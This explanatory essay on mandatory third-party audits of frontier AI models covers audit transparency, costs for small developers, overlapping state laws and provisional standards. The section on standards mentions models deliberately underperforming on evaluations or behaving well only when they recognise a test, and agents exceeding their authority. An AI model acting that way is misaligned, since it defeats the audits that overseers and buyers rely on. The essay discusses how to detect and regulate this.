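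Clear reports would help careful readers, but many people will only see that a product passed. The supervisor should also publish how often each auditor fails a client and how often inspectors find serious faults in the auditor's work. Buyers should be able to see, for example, that an auditor has approved 40 systems in a row.

### Small developers

A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. Large developers can also spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more products. They may therefore support strict rules partly because their smaller competitors can't afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and called for compulsory outside tests, with the government able to block a dangerous model.

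The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold. This protects most start-ups, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk and remain affordable for smaller developers. A public fund could pay for basic tests when a small company's model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company would then need a full audit only if those tests found a serious problem.

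Separate rules in each state also hurt small companies more than large ones. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed California's SB 813, pointed to similar but distinct proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. A developer could have to pay for several audits of the same model. The earlier version of the bill that the Assembly committee examined would have let a company reuse an audit done under substantially similar rules, and other states could adopt that provision even though they disagree on much else.

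### Writing standards before the methods are ready

Evaluators can't yet reliably tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming or behaving well only because it recognises a test. Writing today's methods into law might force auditors to keep using them after better ones appear. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, and that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 couldn't match them.

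Waiting is also risky. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that act late may leave people exposed to serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum wants the science of evaluation and longer-term standards to develop in parallel. Anthropic's position has changed faster than evaluation methods have developed. In 2024 it thought governments and companies should experiment before deciding what to test for, but by June 2026 Amodei said that the risks were "clearly here" and that binding regulation was necessary.

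Some standards could become compulsory now because they don't depend on solving the hard scientific problems. An auditor can already record the exact version of a model, obtain the logs, disclose conflicts of interest and rerun a random sample of the developer's tests. A precise limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority is harder to justify, so the first figure should be provisional.

In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as interim rules, which let inspections start without years of drafting. But some of those rules were still in force two decades later. Provisional AI standards should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps two years after adoption, so that the body responsible has to defend or replace them.
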